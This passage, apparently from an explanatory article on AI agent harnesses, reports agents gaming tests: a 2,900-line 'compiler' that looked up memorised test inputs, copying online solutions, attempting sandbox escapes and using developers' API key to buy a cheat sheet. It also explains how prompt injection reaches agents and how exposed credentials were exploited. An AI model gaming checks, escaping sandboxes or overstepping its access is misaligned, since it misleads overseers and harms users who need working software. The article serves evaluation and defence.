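| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem across 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which try one feature at a time. A hidden set tries the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The measure is

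Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden)

where *s* is the share of tests passed. An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 52% of the hidden ones has a gap of 46 points, and Claude Code's average gap was in fact between 43 and 48 points under three different search strategies.

The gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points on projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

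Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table, which is hard to call an honest mistake, but a database whose features work separately and fail together may just be badly designed. Both kinds of failure are serious for someone who needs working software. Because the gap includes both, it is a better measure of how far visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat.

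As agents spent more steps refining their programs, typical gaps stayed above zero and the most severe ones often grew, which makes sense if every step selects for the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated them.

Outright cheating can be much rarer in other settings. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed runs on 40 Cybench security exercises and found that GPT-5 used a solution from the internet in three cases, o3 did so in one, and the other models it checked never did. NIST warns that the threat may grow as models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

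The obvious remedy is to keep the answers and the grading program out of the agent's reach, and to accept work only after it passes tests the agent has never seen. People also need to read the records of the runs. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing attempt on its leaderboard and scores attempts that exploit a loophole as zero. Dementyev, Petrov and Turner had to strengthen their benchmark's sandbox (the closed environment where an agent runs code) several times, mostly after real escape attempts (*The Agents on Rails Files*, 2026).

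### A new model under old code

Fischer argues that harnesses make commercial sense because a company can replace the model and keep the code. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) offers some support. The researchers used an automatic search to develop a coding harness with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, then ran it unchanged in five other settings, and the score improved in all five. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and a small Gemini model 5.1. The other two settings used GPT-5.4 at different effort levels, where the gain was 2.3 points, or two tasks out of 89.

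*SEAGym* (2026) found a less reliable pattern when it swapped harnesses between models:

| Harness developed with | Model that used it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | +5.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM | −7.3 points |
| DeepSeek | GLM | +7.3 points |
| DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | −3.6 points |

These scores are for tasks like the ones used to develop the harnesses. On less familiar tasks, the GPT-5.4 harness lowered GPT-5.4's score by 7.5 points, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks even when the model stays the same.

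A harness can also do more harm to a later version of the same model. *JoMoHa* (2026) tested a fixed harness on simulated household tasks with successive versions of a model in training. The harness lowered one version's success rate by 4 points and the next version's by 17. In one task, the harness failed to record that cleaning was already complete. The later version finished that task in 14 turns without the harness, but used all 50 turns with it. The harness still had some value in another task, where the same version without it cleaned a potato and carried it to the right place but never put it down.

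The jumploops harness also became less effective when GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5 it scored 89.9%, well above the published 83.8% for Codex, but Codex scored 88.8% when the developer reran it, only one task behind. The developer traced part of the decline with GPT-5.6 to Codex's base prompt, which had dropped most of its engineering advice for the new model. So part of the harness had changed along with the model, and comparing the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 scores can't separate the two effects.

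Sometimes a workaround for one model stops being useful with a newer one. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end jobs early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic added code that periodically cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets no longer helped.

A prompt change made for a new model can also hurt an older one. Shortly before releasing Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. A broader test later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic now plans to test each prompt change on every model and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model.

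This evidence suggests that only some parts of a harness carry over to another model. Code that supplies something every model needs, such as a test result or a permanent log, has a good chance of helping the next model, while advice that corrects one model's habits is much less likely to help. The developer has to measure how well each part carries over and know which model is answering. Arjmandi's program checked the model identifier returned by the provider before each stage of the study. Asking the model about itself didn't help, because DeepSeek gave three different dates for the end of its training data.

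### Text the model may obey

A model prompted directly reads mainly what the user types or pastes. An agent also reads web pages, emails, files and the output of tools, much of it written by strangers. Prompt injection means putting instructions in that material in the hope that a model will follow them. For example, an agent might be summarising a supplier's email that includes an instruction to forward the customer list.

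Ordinary software has a related weakness. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, Gemini CLI passed a model's commit message to the command line. The message contained backticks, and the command line treats text between backticks as a command, so it tried to run part of the message and dropped those words from the text. A programmer can fix this by passing the message separately from the command. A language model has no equally firm separation, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all arrive as tokens in one prompt. Training can make a model more likely to ignore the email's instructions, but can't guarantee that it will.

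Letting an agent read more pages makes a harness more useful, but it also makes the agent more likely to encounter a hostile instruction. If one page in 1,000 contains such an instruction, an agent that reads 200 pages has an 18% chance of encountering at least one.

It is safest to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, so the harness has to limit the harm that can result. In Anthropic's early single-container design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials for other services. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment, and could then use the credentials to start new sessions without the same restrictions. Anthropic now keeps the credentials outside the sandbox. When the model calls an outside service, a separate program fetches the credential and makes the request, so the credential never reaches the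 model or the harness.

Credentials that an agent can access are a risk even without an attacker. In the benchmark run by Dementyev and colleagues, one agent used the developers' API key to pay for a cheat sheet.

However, hiding a credential doesn't limit the actions it allows. An agent that can send email through a secure service can still send the wrong email. Permissions therefore need to match the job. An agent that summarises messages needs to read them but not send any, and one that repairs a program may need to write to only one folder. Anthropic points out that narrow permissions depend on guesses about what a model can't do with limited access, and that those guesses get riskier as models improve. That is a good reason to hide credentials as well as narrow permissions, and to require a person's approval for anything expensive or hard to undo. All of these limits have to be in code,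 because a model may follow a hostile instruction instead of a rule in its prompt.

### Testing one system and deploying another

Testing a bare model can badly understate how well it performs in a good harness. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model solved 24.7% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with mini-swe-agent and 35.0% with a harness developed alongside the model. With mini-swe-agent, it ended 155 tasks without submitting a change, compared with 64 with its own harness. The lower score understated the model's ability because so many tasks ended without a submission.

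This matters more when the test is supposed to show that a model is safe to release. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If the choice of harness made a similar difference on a test of a dangerous skill, it could decide whether the model passed. Outsiders can also build a better harness after release, so the result can go out of date even if the weights don't change.

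A harness can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. METR believes that the prompts in an evaluation harness and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A low rate of cheating in one harness is therefore weak evidence about another. For METR's evaluation, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up the Codex harness, a version of the model called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. Such help lets an evaluator get closer to the model's full ability, though METR's summary gives no separate estimate for Codex.

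METR judged that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this mostly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because its own measurement was so uncertain. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Evaluators need two tests. One should show what a determined user could get a model to do, using the strongest harness available, high effort, suitable tools and many attempts, since one success may be enough to cause harm. The other should show how a product will behave, using that exact product with its permissions and safeguards. Testing only the bare model may overstate the danger of a product that blocks certain actions, or understate the danger of one that supplies new tools.

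A company's staff may test a different version of its product from the one the public uses. Anthropic's staff often used internal versions of Claude Code with features still in development, and one internal experiment made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

### What code makes easier

At least people can find and change the cause of most of these failures. Anthropic could remove lines from its prompt one at a time and measure the effect of each, which nobody can do with a habit spread across billions of weights. The company could also withdraw a bad instruction for every user at once, without retraining a model.

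Good logs let people correct mistakes long after a run ends. Arjmandi's harness saved the raw token counts for each turn, so when a reviewer found the error in the cost figures, Arjmandi could recalculate them without rerunning the experiment. The counting error exactly explained the original figures for 693 of the 703 runs with usable records.

Code can also enforce a limit on spending, time or access regardless of what the model writes, but the limit won't work properly if the number it checks is wrong. Arjmandi's program estimated the cost of runs in progress before starting another, and stopped when the total got too high. The counting error had inflated the neutral harness's costs five- to eightfold, so the program stopped the study well before real spending reached the limit. Scores for the four strongest combinations were about 5 points higher at that stage than at the end, possibly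 because slow runs hadn't finished. The published results would have been misleading if the study had ended there.

Requiring approval takes only a few lines:

```
if action in needs_approval:
    if not person_approves(action):
        return "refused"
run(action)
```

Requiring human approval works best for a short list of serious actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. Someone who has to approve 300 file edits a day will probably stop reading them.

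Developers sometimes disagree about whether to fix a failure in the harness or in the model. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without permission, and suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem needed "to be addressed at the model level". Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 of Chen and colleagues' 255 cases and explicitly blamed the model in 39. A better model may overwrite fewer files, but a working version check would protect the user when it still overwrites one.

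People can read the code and still miss the problem, as happened with the reasoning bug. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

### Tests to repeat after every change

A change to the model, the prompt or the harness can cause any of these failures, so each one calls for the same set of tests:

| Test | Faults it can reveal |
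|---|---|
| Feed the harness saved replies that are empty, malformed or missing an argument | Crashes, raw errors and retry loops |
| Continue a session after a long pause and after compaction, then ask about its beginning | Lost reasoning, edits or requests |
| Stop the harness and its tools partway through a job | Hangs and lost work |
| Reach the time limit with a good answer already saved | Discarded answers |
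| Grade the work with hidden tests and read some of the passing runs | Gaming of the checker |
| Put a harmless planted instruction in a tool result, and separately request a forbidden action | Obedience to outside text and missing permission limits |
| Repeat a fixed set of ordinary tasks, recording pass^*k*, cost and time | Lower accuracy or consistency |
| Remove each part of the harness in turn | Parts that no longer help |

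The ordinary tasks need to be numerous. If *d* is the share of tasks on which two versions get different results, the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference of δ about 80% of the time is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85*d* / δ²

With *d* = 0.1 and a drop of 3 percentage points, that comes to about 870 tasks. A developer with 50 tasks can detect a very large drop but will miss most drops of the size that Anthropic's instruction caused.

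Small edits to a harness can each pass a separate test and still lower its score when combined. In *HarnessX* (2026), an automatic search checked every edit before keeping it. After several edits of the same type, one configuration's score on a customer service benchmark fell by 14 points in a single round, because the edits interacted in ways the separate checks had missed. The score recovered two rounds later. Running the full test set on an older, trusted version as well as the latest one makes such declines easier to see.

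The set should also keep tasks that the agent has handled well for months, because a developer who tests only the new features would miss a decline on older tasks. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) expanded the harness around a fixed model and found that the model could get worse at tasks it had previously done, by up to 34.7%.
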